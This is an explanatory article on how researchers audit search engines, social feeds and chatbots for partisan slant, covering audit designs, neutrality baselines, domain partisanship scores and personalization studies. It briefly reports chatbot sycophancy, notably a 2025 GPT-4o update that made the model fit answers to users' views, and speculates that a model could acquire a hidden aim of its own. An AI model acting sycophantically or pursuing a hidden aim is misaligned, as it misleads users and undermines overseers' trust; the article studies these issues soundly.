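# What audits of search engines and social media feeds teach about detecting political slant in chatbots

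## What is a partisan-bias audit, and what is different about a chatbot?

A partisan-bias audit tests whether a search engine, social media feed or chatbot tilts towards one political side. Auditors work from outside the company that runs the system. They feed it inputs they choose, or record what it shows to ordinary users, and compare the outputs. They look for slant, which is a systematic tilt towards one side, measured against a stated baseline. One lopsided answer does not amount to slant, and finding slant does not show whether anyone intended it.

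Researchers have audited search engines and feeds for more than a decade, but started auditing chatbots more recently. Chatbots generate their answers with a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what text comes next. OpenAI says its chatbot, ChatGPT, has 1.2 billion active users, according to the Free Press Journal article *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026).

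### The five audit designs

In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. Social scientists later used them to study employers. They sent out fictitious job applications with equal education and experience, some under the name Emily and some under the name Lakisha, and compared the replies. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, a gap in replies pointed to race. In this tradition, "audit" means a field experiment and has little to do with checking a company's books.

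Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed doing something similar to online platforms. Their opening case was SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines launched in 1960. Employees noticed that users tended to choose the first flight on the screen, and they picked sorting criteria that matched the strengths of American's own flights. In 1984 US regulators made such systems disclose their criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that internet platforms would ever disclose as much, and they described five ways to investigate an algorithm:

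- A code audit means reading the algorithm itself. It can reveal the rules, but rarely what the rules do once they meet real data. Expert programmers have disagreed in public about the effect of ranking code that the forum site Reddit published in full view.
- Auditors can survey users about what they saw, or ask them to share their searches. This captures ordinary use without disturbing the platform. It cannot establish causes, because nobody assigned the users to conditions at random, and people misremember. Software that saves the pages automatically solves only the memory problem.
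- In a scraping audit a script sends many queries and stores the results. It shows what the system returns to those queries, not what real people ask or see.
- Sock puppets are accounts that researchers run and that pose as ordinary users. Two puppets that differ in one attribute can show that the attribute caused a difference in output. Whether a script behaves enough like a person for the result to hold outside the test is another matter.
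- Crowdsourced collection replaces the scripts with paid or volunteer testers who carry out set tasks and hand over the results. It combines real people with some control, at a higher cost, but a set task still does not show what those people would have searched for on their own.

Sandvig and colleagues thought crowdsourcing was the most promising method, partly because they feared that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made scraping and using sock puppets a crime, while paying people to type the same queries was probably safe. That worry has eased somewhat. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 court decision as permission to break a platform's terms of service for research, and reports running 1,120 sock puppets on the social network X in November 2024.

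Housing audits estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, and no single landlord mattered much. An audit of an algorithm usually targets one named company, which has a strong reason to dispute the result and can most easily dispute the baseline.

### Slanted compared with what?

Suppose a search for a new tax bill returns ten links, six of them to left-leaning outlets. The page tilts left compared with an even split. But if left-leaning outlets wrote seven in ten of all the articles about the bill, the page tilts slightly right compared with the available coverage. Both descriptions are correct because they use different baselines.

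Equal treatment of the two sides is the baseline closest to the old résumé studies. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes a test of this kind in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The test used 1,350 pairs of prompts, each with two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. Anthropic then checked whether both answers showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. This method works well where each side deserves an equally good advocate, but badly where the sides disagree about a fact and one of them is wrong.

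Expert consensus is the natural standard for factual disputes. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that giving opposing perspectives equal space can mislead users about how credible each one is. Consensus among climate scientists can settle whether the climate is changing, but it can't settle questions of value, such as whether a carbon tax is worth its cost.

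A third candidate is the distribution of public opinion. Researchers put survey questions to a model and compare its answers with the population's. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that nobody has argued why this distribution, or the zero point of a political orientation test, should count as neutral. The objection seems right. The comparison can usefully show that a model's answers differ from the public's, but calling that difference slant requires a further argument.

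Auditors of search engines and feeds often compare the output with the available sources instead. Morosini and colleagues compared X's algorithmic feed with its chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts ordered by time. For search, researchers can score websites by which party's supporters share their links, then compare the top results with the rest. This method isolates the slant that the ranking adds, but it misses any slant already in the sources. A chatbot that answers from its training has no set of sources that an outsider could list and compare with its answers.

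Another option is to compare the system with its own past behaviour, which requires no theory of neutrality. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that the company's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors on its measure of bias. Such a comparison detects change, but it misses a lean that has stayed constant. To judge the level of bias, OpenAI relied on its own published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, and wrote reference answers to illustrate them, though even those answers did not score zero.

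Stray and colleagues base their baseline for neutrality on the judgement of the people who disagree. The two sides' average approval of a response is *s*₁ and *s*₂, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The neutral response is the one with the smallest gap |*s*₁ − *s*₂|, after excluding any response for which an alternative would please one side more without pleasing the other less. Without this exclusion, a refusal that annoys everyone equally would count as neutral. In a study with 7,434 American participants and 20 divisive issues, a response with one short paragraph for each side came closest to neutral most often. Its approval gap averaged under 5%, and participants' approval of it was less than 10% below their approval of a response that simply took their side.

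What an audit measures can affect whether it finds a slant. In Anthropic's test of November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, all scored between 95% and 97% for even-handedness. Stray and colleagues tested later models by approval and found that the default answers of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Meta's Llama leaned liberal on average, while Grok's did not. These results do not flatly contradict each other, because the models differ and the tests measure different things. A model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still answer a simple question in a way that one side likes better.

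An audit's verdict sometimes stays the same when the definition of neutrality changes. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compared xAI's encyclopedia with Wikipedia, used language models to judge articles by a definition of neutrality inspired by Wikipedia's own rule. When the researchers removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, the direction of the judgements hardly changed. This suggests that the result didn't depend much on the prompt's wording, but the test still had a baseline, because a model given no definition falls back on whatever notion of neutrality it learned in training.

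Fisher and colleagues argue that no neutral point exists, because the middle of the spectrum is also a political position and silence favours whichever side is already stronger. They still think neutrality can be a matter of degree, which is enough for an audit if the auditor states the baseline.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A search engine selects and ranks pages that other people wrote, while a chatbot composes new text. Several layers of the chatbot system shape that text. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) distinguishes the trained model from the product that a company builds around it.

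Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across huge collections of text. What it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. At this stage the model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with a question about Germany. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model on examples of requests and good responses, and a few thousand examples can be enough.

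Next, human raters rank several answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer adjusts the chatbot's model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The raters follow the company's written rules as well as their own judgement. Politics enters here because someone has to decide which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. Raters also tend to prefer agreeable answers, which is one cause of sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to the user's apparent views.

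The finished model then goes into a harness, the instructions, tools, memory and filters that turn it into a product. These include the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that the company places before every conversation. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that a small change to the prompt moved many models towards answers that users perceived as more neutral.

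Memory adds notes from the user's earlier conversations. A search tool may fetch current web pages, and the model chooses which to cite. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) held the search results fixed and changed only the stored notes about the user. A note that the user preferred a certain news publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three cited sources. OpenAI left web search out of its bias evaluation because separate systems retrieve and select the sources. That is a reasonable way to study a model, but the score does not cover the whole product.

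Finally, a chatbot's answers depend partly on chance. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software typically draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same question can produce different answers a minute apart. Fisher and colleagues point out that a model could be neutral on average but one-sided in a particular reply. Hagar therefore treats a single answer as one draw from a distribution and repeats every test. Search auditors had a similar problem on a smaller scale, and ran identical control accounts to measure how much results varied by chance.

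### What an update changes

A company can change any of these layers. It can edit the system prompt in minutes or train the model further and replace its weights. Users reach the model through the company's servers, so they all get the new version whether or not they know about it.

An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, shows how quickly a chatbot can change. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). The update made the model markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage and began fully restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

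The update combined several changes, partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a new signal for scoring answers during training. OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but the launch checks included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The problem did not concern party politics, but a partisan shift could reach users in the same way, and an outside auditor would have had only a few days to record the faulty version.

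Hagar notes that the model name a researcher requests may not correspond to a stable underlying model, so the model may change while its name stays the same. Averages can also hide a change. Timoneda compared two releases of Grok and found that the newer one had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservatives, although its average position stayed flat.

### Why slant does not reveal intent

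If a model writes a forceful essay for gun control and a weak one against it, an auditor can't tell why from the two essays alone. The training text may have contained more good essays for gun control, raters may have preferred them, or the company's instructions may have favoured them. An employee or an intruder could have tampered with the training data or the system prompt. In principle, the model could even have acquired an aim of its own during training that the difference serves.

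Timoneda concludes that an outside observer usually cannot tell which step produced a behaviour, because developers disclose only part of the process. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which tests models' political values through role-play, likewise says that understanding of where political bias originates is limited. Developers cannot always tell either. OpenAI had every record of its April 2025 update but could offer only an early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

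Experiments can help identify the cause of a slant. If a researcher changes only the system prompt and the slant disappears, the prompt was at least part of the cause. Hagar designed a framework for such swaps on top of an existing open-source harness, though commercial products rarely permit them. Even a successful swap doesn't reveal the motive, since a clumsy instruction and a partisan one can have the same effect. The motive became certain in the SABRE case because the president of American Airlines told Congress that the company had built the system to favour its own flights. Auditors can seldom count on such an admission, so it makes sense to measure the slant first and investigate its cause separately, with other kinds of evidence.

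The puzzle about intent applies to search engines and feeds as well. Chatbots differ from them much more in what an auditor can collect, though the distinction is becoming less clear now that Google puts model-written summaries on its results pages.

| | Results page | Feed | Chatbot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of output | Ranked links, with snippets and answer boxes | A running sequence of posts | Free text, sometimes with cited sources |
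| Randomness | Some noise, which identical control accounts can measure | Hard to separate from history, since earlier posts and clicks affect later ones | New wording, and sometimes new content, on each run |
| Dependence on the user | Query and location, possibly past activity | Profile, followed accounts and past behaviour | Phrasing, earlier turns of the conversation and stored memories |
| Public visibility | Anyone can enter the same query | Many posts are public, but only the account holder sees the sequence | Usually only the user sees it |

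## How is the partisanship of search results measured?

A results page is a short, ordered list of links to websites. An auditor can measure its partisanship by giving each website a score and combining the scores, without reading the linked articles. Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018) developed a version of this method in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, and several later studies have reused it.

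### How a website gets its score

The researchers started with a large panel of Twitter users whom they had matched to US voter registration records, so they knew each person's party. Media Cloud's *3 Approaches to Quantifying US Partisanship in News Sources*, a guide from a project that collects online news for researchers, puts the panel at around 500,000 users. From there the score takes four steps:

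1. Collect the links that panel members shared and cut each one down to its domain, so that every article on CNN's site counts as cnn.com.
2. Count the shares of each domain by Democrats and by Republicans, and drop any domain with fewer than 50 shares.
3. Divide each party's count by that party's total in the panel. Call the results *d* for Democrats and *r* for Republicans.
4. Calculate the domain score:

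score = (*r* − *d*) / (*r* + *d*)

A website scores −1 if only Democrats shared it, 1 if only Republicans did, and 0 if equal proportions of the two parties did.

Dividing by the party totals can change an outlet's score substantially. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) gives the counts behind some of the scores. Democrats in the panel shared the *Wall Street Journal* 43,926 times and Republicans 20,504 times. On raw counts, the newspaper would score −0.36 and look left-leaning. The published numbers fit the formula only if the panel had about 2.19 Democrats for every Republican. Relative to their numbers, the two parties shared the newspaper almost equally, so it scores 0.01.

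| Website | Shares by Democrats | Shares by Republicans | Score on raw counts | Domain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dailykos.com | 11,960 | 945 | −0.85 | −0.71 |
| nytimes.com | 118,142 | 31,689 | −0.58 | −0.26 |
| cnn.com | 72,278 | 26,039 | −0.47 | −0.12 |
| wsj.com | 43,926 | 20,504 | −0.36 | 0.01 |
| foxnews.com | 13,318 | 24,953 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| breitbart.com | 1,661 | 5,122 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

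People who share links can also be sorted without voter records. Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center labelled about 44,000 Twitter users as liberal or conservative according to whether they had retweeted Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump, since hardly anyone retweeted both. An older score from Facebook data relied on users who stated their own politics. Robertson and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between the Facebook score and their own. The two panels came from different platforms and their members' party was established in different ways, so a correlation this high makes it unlikely that the scores are an accident of one sample. The scores seem to capture who shares what, but it is harder to tell whether that is a good guide to what a page contains.

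### From links to a page score

A plain average of the links' scores would count the tenth link as heavily as the first, although people click far more often near the top. Auditors therefore use a rank-weighted average. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, set out the calculation for Twitter's search function, and Robertson's team adapted rank-weighted measures of this kind to Google. Let *s*₁ be the score of the top link, *s*₂ the score of the next one, and so on down to *s*ₙ. First take the mean of the top *k* links, for every *k* from 1 to *n*:

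*B*(*k*) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ) / *k*

Then average those running means:

*W* = [*B*(1) + *B*(2) + … + *B*(*n*)] / *n*

Higher links get more weight because they enter more of the running means. The top link enters all of them, and the bottom link enters only one. On a page with ten scored links, the first carries 29% of the weight, the top three together carry 63%, and the tenth carries 1%. Kulshrestha and colleagues took the idea from average precision, a standard way to grade search engines. The weights approximate how people divide their attention, so an auditor with click data might well choose others.

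To handle links without a score, Kulshrestha and colleagues suggest leaving them out and renumbering the rest. If a page opens with a candidate's own site, a Twitter profile and a Wikipedia entry, none of them scored, a newspaper in fourth place would then be weighted as the first result.

### Separating the ranking from the sources

A page's lean can come from the ranking or from the available coverage, and Kulshrestha and colleagues split the two. What they call input bias is the plain average score of all the items that match the query. It is the lean that a user would see, on average, if the search engine showed matching items at random. Output bias is the rank-weighted average of the list that the user actually gets. Ranking bias is the difference:

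ranking bias = output bias − input bias

Suppose that only four pages match a query, and the search engine lists them in an order that gives the scores 0.2, −0.1, −0.4 and −0.3. The input bias is their plain mean, −0.15. The running means are 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.15, and the output bias is their average, 0. The ranking has therefore moved the results 0.15 to the right, slightly more than the distance between the *New York Times* and CNN in the table. If the order were reversed, the output bias would be −0.27, and the ranking would have moved the results 0.12 to the left.

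Now suppose that forty pages match the query, with an average score of 0.05, and that the same four appear on the first page in the original order. The output bias is still 0, but the input bias is now 0.05, so the ranking bias is −0.05. The search engine has moved the results to the left overall, but an auditor who looked only at the first page would think it had moved them to the right, because the order of the four links favours the right.

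Kulshrestha and colleagues could calculate the full version because they could collect the pool that Twitter's search drew on, which was every tweet containing the search words. They ran 25 political queries in December 2015, during a week with one Democratic and one Republican presidential debate. They scored each tweet by its author's political leaning, which they inferred from the accounts the author followed. (Their scale runs the other way, with 1 for Democrats and −1 for Republicans.) The pool leaned Democratic on average, and the ranking changed the size of the lean and sometimes its direction.

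The results for individual candidates show why the split is useful. Tweets about the most popular candidate in each party came disproportionately from the other side, presumably because opponents had a lot to say. Twitter's ranking reduced this imbalance for the leading Democrat and increased it for the leading Republican. Measuring only the output would have shown that the Republican fared worse, but not that part of the difference existed before Twitter ranked the tweets.

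Nobody outside Google can list every page that a search might have returned. Robertson and colleagues compared the rank-weighted average partisanship of each results page with its unweighted average. Their figure reflects the order of the links on the page but not Google's choice of which links to include, which is arguably the more important decision.

### What the audits found

For the 2018 audit, Robertson and colleagues recruited 187 people after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. The participants completed a survey and installed a browser extension that automatically ran searches on their own computers and collected the results pages. In the terms of Sandvig and colleagues, this is crowdsourced collection. Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018) studied the same participants in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*. The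 team recruited them weekly, starting on inauguration day and continuing for four more weeks.

Results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than results near the top. Google's ranking therefore moved pages to the right of their plain average, because the formula for scoring a whole page gives more weight to the top links.

The 2018 audit does not show that Google was promoting conservative sites. According to PsyPost, a more recent study of Google results on immigration found that the first few links were almost always neutral and often led to government sites or Wikipedia. Links that were more opinionated or more positive about immigration tended to rank lower. If something similar happened in 2017, Google could have moved its pages to the right without any political motive, by ranking reference and official sites above left-leaning commentary. The 2018 audit did not test this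 explanation.

The size and direction of the lean also varied with the query and with the part of the page, such as ordinary links or answer boxes. Any single figure for "Google's lean" therefore depends on what the auditor searched for. Two later audits dealt with this by searching for the name of every politician in a defined group.

Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Search Media and Elections*, collected the first page of Google results for every candidate for federal office in the 2018 US elections. They repeated the searches daily for six months and gathered more than 4 million links. The candidates numbered over 3,000, of whom 878 reached the general election ballot, according to Stanford University's *Search results not biased along party lines, Stanford scholars find*. The team applied the Berkman Klein scores to the news sites in the results. It left out social media, campaign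 websites and encyclopedias because partisanship scores would have meant little for them.

Most of the news sources were centrist, with a slight tilt towards the centre-left. Two large clusters of sites were highly partisan, one on the left and a more pronounced one on the right. Searches for sitting members of Congress returned much less partisan sources than searches for their challengers. The researchers point out that incumbents tend to be more moderate, though the mainstream press may also write more about people already in office.

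The evidence indicates that Google was not shutting out news sites from either side, and that the sites it showed had, on the whole, politically mixed audiences. Jeff Hancock, one of the researchers, went further, concluding that Google's algorithm was not biased along political lines and instead emphasised authoritative sources. But the team had no measure of what else Google could have shown, so it could not tell whether the mix came from Google's ranking or from the news available. A mixed audience also does not show that a source is authoritative.

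Wan, Guo and colleagues (2025) report a much larger audit in *Searching for Elected Officials*. Every day from 1 September to 31 December 2020, the team searched Google for members of the US House of Representatives, from locations in all 435 congressional districts and Washington, DC. The searches produced 20.1 million results pages containing 302 million results.

The partisanship of the results did not differ significantly between Democratic and Republican members. This comparison is a better test than checking whether the average page scores 0, because if the scale places every mainstream newspaper slightly too far left, it does so for both groups, and the error largely cancels out.

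However, seven domains, including Twitter and Wikipedia, supplied 64.2% of all results, which left little room for a difference between the parties. Google also ranked websites and social media accounts controlled by the politicians above news media, local outlets above national ones, and reliable news above unreliable news. A Democrat's Twitter profile and a Republican's are intensely partisan in opposite directions, but they get the same score under any method that scores by domain. The audit is therefore good evidence that Google treated the two parties' members alike in its choice of websites, but much weaker evidence about the political content a voter would have read there.

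Searches for the same member on the same day also gave similar results wherever in the country they were run. This finding is useful for future audits because searching from every district multiplied the work by more than 400.

Mustafaraj, Lurie and Devine, in *The Case for Voter-Centered Audits of Search Engines*, object that audits based on searches for politicians' names test whether a search engine is fair to candidates, and consider the public only indirectly. A voter may never type a House member's name, and may instead search for a tax, a scandal or a polling place. Trielli and Diakopoulos (2020) partly addressed this objection in *Partisan search behavior and Google results in the 2018 U.S. midterm elections* by collecting search terms for Senate candidates from people of differing ideologies and running those searches.

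Advocacy groups use simpler methods and reach harsher verdicts. NewsBusters' *Google Caught Rigging Trump Nominee Searches by Massive Margins* (2025) describes searches for the names of Trump's nominees that the conservative Media Research Center ran on 26 December 2024 and 2 January 2025. The group sorted the results using AllSides' media bias ratings, found double-digit ratios in favour of left-leaning outlets, and called this rigging.

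Even if the ratios are accurate, the accusation could be wrong, because the ratios describe only what Google showed, not how much each side had published about the nominees. Labels also exaggerate small differences, because an outlet just left of centre counts as much as one on the far left. A page full of mainstream newspapers may therefore have a large ratio but a page score near 0.

### What a domain score leaves out

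A score of zero on this scale means that equal proportions of the Democrats and Republicans in one Twitter panel shared an outlet, not that the outlet is neutral. The *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and CNN all score below zero, and Google shows such outlets often, so its pages tend to have slightly negative averages. Robertson and colleagues say that these averages do not imply a left-leaning bias. Anyone who argues that they do would have to explain why the sharing habits of party members on Twitter should define balanced news. The score works better for comparing top links with lower ones, one party's politicians with the other's, or what people see with what they click.

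A bigger problem is that the score describes an outlet's audience, while a search engine selects individual articles. A newspaper's news reports, opinion columns and recipes all get the same score. Green, McCabe and colleagues argue that this can misrepresent particular stories, especially those from outlets with moderate scores, because people on social media choose stories that suit them from many sources. An outlet can therefore score near 0 because both parties share the same articles, or because Democrats share half of its articles and Republicans share the other half. In the second case, the page score would stay the same even if Google showed only the articles that Republicans share.

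David Lazer, who helped create the 2018 score, also co-wrote this critique. Robertson and colleagues likewise list the inability to detect differences within a website as a limitation of their 2022 study.

Kulshrestha and colleagues measured a similar error directly. They took 881 tweets from Twitter's search results and asked ten people to rate each one without knowing who had written it. When the raters found a tweet strongly partisan, its author's leaning matched their rating in about three quarters of cases or more. For weakly partisan tweets, the author's leaning was almost no guide to the content. Only 28% of the tweets were strongly partisan, so the method worked well for a minority of posts, whose slant a human reader could easily have seen. A newspaper's articles may be more consistent than a Twitter user's posts, but this is still a reason to trust a domain score for Breitbart more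 than one for the *Wall Street Journal*.

People also share articles to attack them. A Democrat who posts a Breitbart story in outrage moves Breitbart's score to the left as much as a Democrat who posts it with approval. Democrats made about a quarter of the panel's Breitbart shares, and it is unknown how many of them approved of what they shared. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that the Facebook score has it too. It probably pulls the scores of strongly partisan outlets towards 0, so that audits understate how partisan those sites are. The high correlation between the two scores does not rule out this bias, because people denounce articles on both platforms.

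Robertson and colleagues say an advantage of their score is that it covers 19,022 domains, more than other measures of this type. However, only 2,584 of the 11,902 domains they classified as news, or about 22%, had a score. Most of the missing ones are presumably small outlets, which matters little for a search about the president but a good deal for one about a county sheriff.

Scoring the text itself avoids the problems of giving a whole outlet one score. In *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search Snippets*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2019) scored the short extracts under each link. Wang, Dörr and colleagues use language models to rate the political lean and tone of hundreds of news articles a day, by sentence, article and publisher. With ratings like these, an auditor could tell whether Google picks the more conservative articles from a centrist newspaper. But the result would depend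 on what the model rates as conservative, whereas a domain score is at least based on the behaviour of people whose party is on record.

Domain scores also go out of date. Robertson's team applied the scores from the 2018 paper to searches from 2018 and 2020. Since then, Elon Musk has bought Twitter and renamed it X, and many of its users have left or changed their habits. A new panel would not automatically solve this, because dividing by party totals corrects for a change in the number of Democrats but not for a change in which Democrats remain. If the moderates leave first, outlets that only committed partisans like will seem more typical of the party than they are.

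Old scores are most misleading when someone compares Google's average lean in 2018 with its average lean now, because part of any change may come from shifts in the outlets' audiences rather than in the search results. They matter least when an auditor compares two sets of results from the same day that contain mostly the same websites.

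## Do partisans see different search results?

An average page score can hide differences between users. If Google showed left-leaning pages to Democrats and right-leaning pages to Republicans, the average could still be close to 0. In 2011 the writer Eli Pariser called this a "filter bubble", in which an algorithm learns what each person likes and stops showing them anything else. In one of his examples, a search for "Tahrir Square" during the Egyptian revolution gave some people news of the protests and others links to travel agencies.

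### How much do identical accounts differ?

Two people can get different search results for reasons unrelated to who they are. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), an early attempt by Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues to measure the filter bubble, lists several. Google constantly updates its index, its data centres can hold slightly different versions, and it runs experiments that alter some users' results. Recent searches can also change results. When the researchers searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, Google added results about Urban Outfitters in Hawaii, although the computer was in Boston. This effect disappeared after about ten minutes.

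The team removed as many of these causes as it could. All its accounts sent the same query at the same moment, to the same Google address and from neighbouring internet addresses, then waited 11 minutes before the next query. To measure the remaining noise, the researchers set up one extra account as an exact copy of another. Any difference between the two copies had to be chance, so only differences beyond that level counted as personalization:

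personalization = (how often a user's result differs from a control's) − (how often two controls differ from each other)

Suppose a user's third link differs from the control's in 20% of searches, while the third links of two identical controls differ in 8%. Personalization then accounts for 12 percentage points, but an auditor without the second control would attribute all 20 to personalization.

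In autumn 2012 the researchers paid 200 people $2 each to run 80 Google searches through the team's server. As controls, two scripts with fresh accounts ran each search at the same time. The users' results differed from the controls' 11.7 percentage points more often than the controls' differed from each other. Links near the top varied least. Political queries were among the most personalized, but many of the differences the team examined concerned location, such as the nearest branch of a shop. In an extended version, Hannák and colleagues (2017) put the figure for Bing at 15.8% and found no noticeable personalization on DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users.

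To find the causes, the team built sock puppets that differed in one feature at a time. Only location and being logged in to Google made a measurable difference. Past searches, clicks and browsing had no measurable effect, which seems to count against a filter bubble. But the puppets' histories imitated people of different ages, incomes, education levels, genders and ethnic groups, not supporters of different parties, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about partisans.

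People arguing about filter bubbles have not always accounted for noise in search results. TechRadar's *Google search results are personalized even when incognito, study finds* describes a 2018 test by DuckDuckGo, a competitor of Google, in which 87 people searched for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccines" and got markedly different results. According to Search Engine Land, Google replied that it personalizes very little and that results also vary with location and language. Differences between users' results suggest a filter bubble only if they are larger than the differences between identical accounts and correspond to the users' own views.

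### The audit after the 2017 inauguration

Robertson and colleagues looked for personalization in the search results of 187 people recruited around the time of Donald Trump's inauguration. Their browser extension ran each search simultaneously in an ordinary window and an incognito window, which withholds the cookies that let websites recognize a visitor. The extension started with 21 terms, such as "Donald Trump", "republican" and "Russia", and added the four completions that Google suggested for each, making 105 searches per person.

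The team compared the two lists of links using rank-biased overlap (RBO), a measure that gives more weight to agreement near the top. If *A*(*d*) is the share of the top *d* links that the two lists have in common, then

RBO = (1 − *p*) × [*A*(1) + *p* · *A*(2) + *p*² · *A*(3) + …]

and the personalization score is 1 − RBO. The number *p*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls. The researchers chose 0.938, which gives the first 13 positions about 80% of the weight, in line with their share of clicks. With this setting, two pages that differ only in the order of the top two links score 0.06. If only the ninth and tenth links swap places, the score is 0.004.

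Personalization was fairly low overall, though 19.3% higher for people logged in to Google. It varied over time and was 37.6% higher on 20 January than on 17 February. Democrats, Republicans and others differed significantly on some days, but not over the whole period. People with slightly positive or slightly negative opinions of Trump got the most personalized pages, whereas if committed partisans were in a filter bubble, we would expect theirs to be the most personalized.

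However, the score doesn't show whether pages moved left or right. If cookies moved Democrats' pages to the left and Republicans' pages to the right by the same amount, both groups would have the same score. The audit also had no second incognito window, so the score includes chance differences. Only 22% of participants, about 41 people, had a positive opinion of Trump.

### What people saw and what they chose

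Everyone in the 2017 audit ran searches the researchers had chosen. Robertson and colleagues then recorded people's own searches in a two-wave study (preprint 2021, *Nature* 2023).

For the 2018 wave, the polling company YouGov surveyed 3,106 people, deliberately including many strong partisans, and 11.5% of them installed the team's browser extension and provided data. In 2020 the team offered the extension to 189,711 respondents in a survey project about Covid-19, and 0.4% took part. The extension saved the first page of results whenever a participant searched Google. In *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'*, Stening (2023) gives the published totals as 102,114 pages from 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 pages from 418 people in 2020.

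The researchers separated exposure, the links Google showed people, from engagement, the pages people opened. They measured engagement in two ways. A "follow" was a visit to one of the links within a minute of seeing it. Overall engagement covered the person's whole browsing history, including sites they reached without Google. They then used domain scores to calculate the average partisanship of the news in each category. The table shows how much further right the average was for strong Republicans than for strong Democrats.

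| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure on Google | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results followed from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Overall engagement | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020, the gap between partisans in the news Google showed them was slightly larger than the distance between the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. The gap in the news they chose to engage with across the web equaled the distance between Fox News and Breitbart. In both waves, the gap in engagement was more than three times the gap in exposure.

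The rows are not perfectly comparable, because more people supplied browsing histories than results pages, and the exposure scores weight the top links more heavily while the engagement scores count every visit equally. Google also altered its activity log between the waves, so the team had to change how it measured follows. The fall from 2018 to 2020 may therefore reflect changes in the sample and tools as well as in behaviour. The order of the three gaps is more convincing, because it stayed the same despite these changes.

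Exposure and choice also differed for unreliable news. In both waves, strong Republicans visited more of it than independents did, but Google did not show them significantly more once the researchers accounted for demographics and queries. About 12% of participants made 90% of the visits to unreliable news sites, so the 2018 result on visits depended largely on a few dozen people.

### How much of the gap comes from the query?

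Even a small gap in exposure could mean that Google treats partisans differently or that partisans search for different things. To distinguish the two, Robertson and colleagues used a statistical method that places each query on a set of scales, based on which words tend to occur together. The method used no information about who had typed a query or which party they supported. The researchers averaged each person's positions on nine of these scales and added the averages to a regression, together with age, race, gender, education and interest in news.

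After the team accounted for queries, the differences in exposure became small and inconsistent. In 2020, for example, strong Republicans had seen news further to the right than independents had, but that difference was no longer statistically significant. Strong Republicans still chose to follow sources further to the right than independents did, by 0.09 in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020, while strong Democrats did not differ significantly from independents.

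The most likely explanation is that Google shows much the same page to people who type the same words, and that partisans type somewhat different words. The researchers became more confident of this. The first version of their preprint, quoted in Hendrix (2022), *'Strong' Republicans Asymmetrically Select Into Echo Chambers When Searching Google, Researchers Conclude*, described a "weak filter bubble effect". The later version suggests that there was no filter bubble in the searches they studied.

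A difference that stops being significant in a sample of a few hundred people may still exist. Queries are also not entirely the user's choice, because Google suggests completions as people type. In the 2017 audit, "China" produced 69 different suggestions among participants, while "2017 US President" gave everyone the same four. If Google steers partisans towards different queries, a regression that adjusts for the query will count part of Google's influence as the user's choice.

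### What the two-wave study leaves open

People who let researchers record their browsing may differ from those who refuse, and in 2020 more than 99% of those surveyed did not take part. Participants could also keep searches out of the data by using an incognito window. The extension did not cover phones, where people may search differently. Both waves predate the AI-written summaries that now appear on Google's results pages.

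A more basic limitation is that the study compares users with each other. If Google moved every page 0.2 to the left, strong Democrats and strong Republicans would both see the change, and the gap between them would stay the same. The study is therefore good evidence against strong partisan personalization in 2018 and 2020, but it can't rule out a slant that affects everyone.

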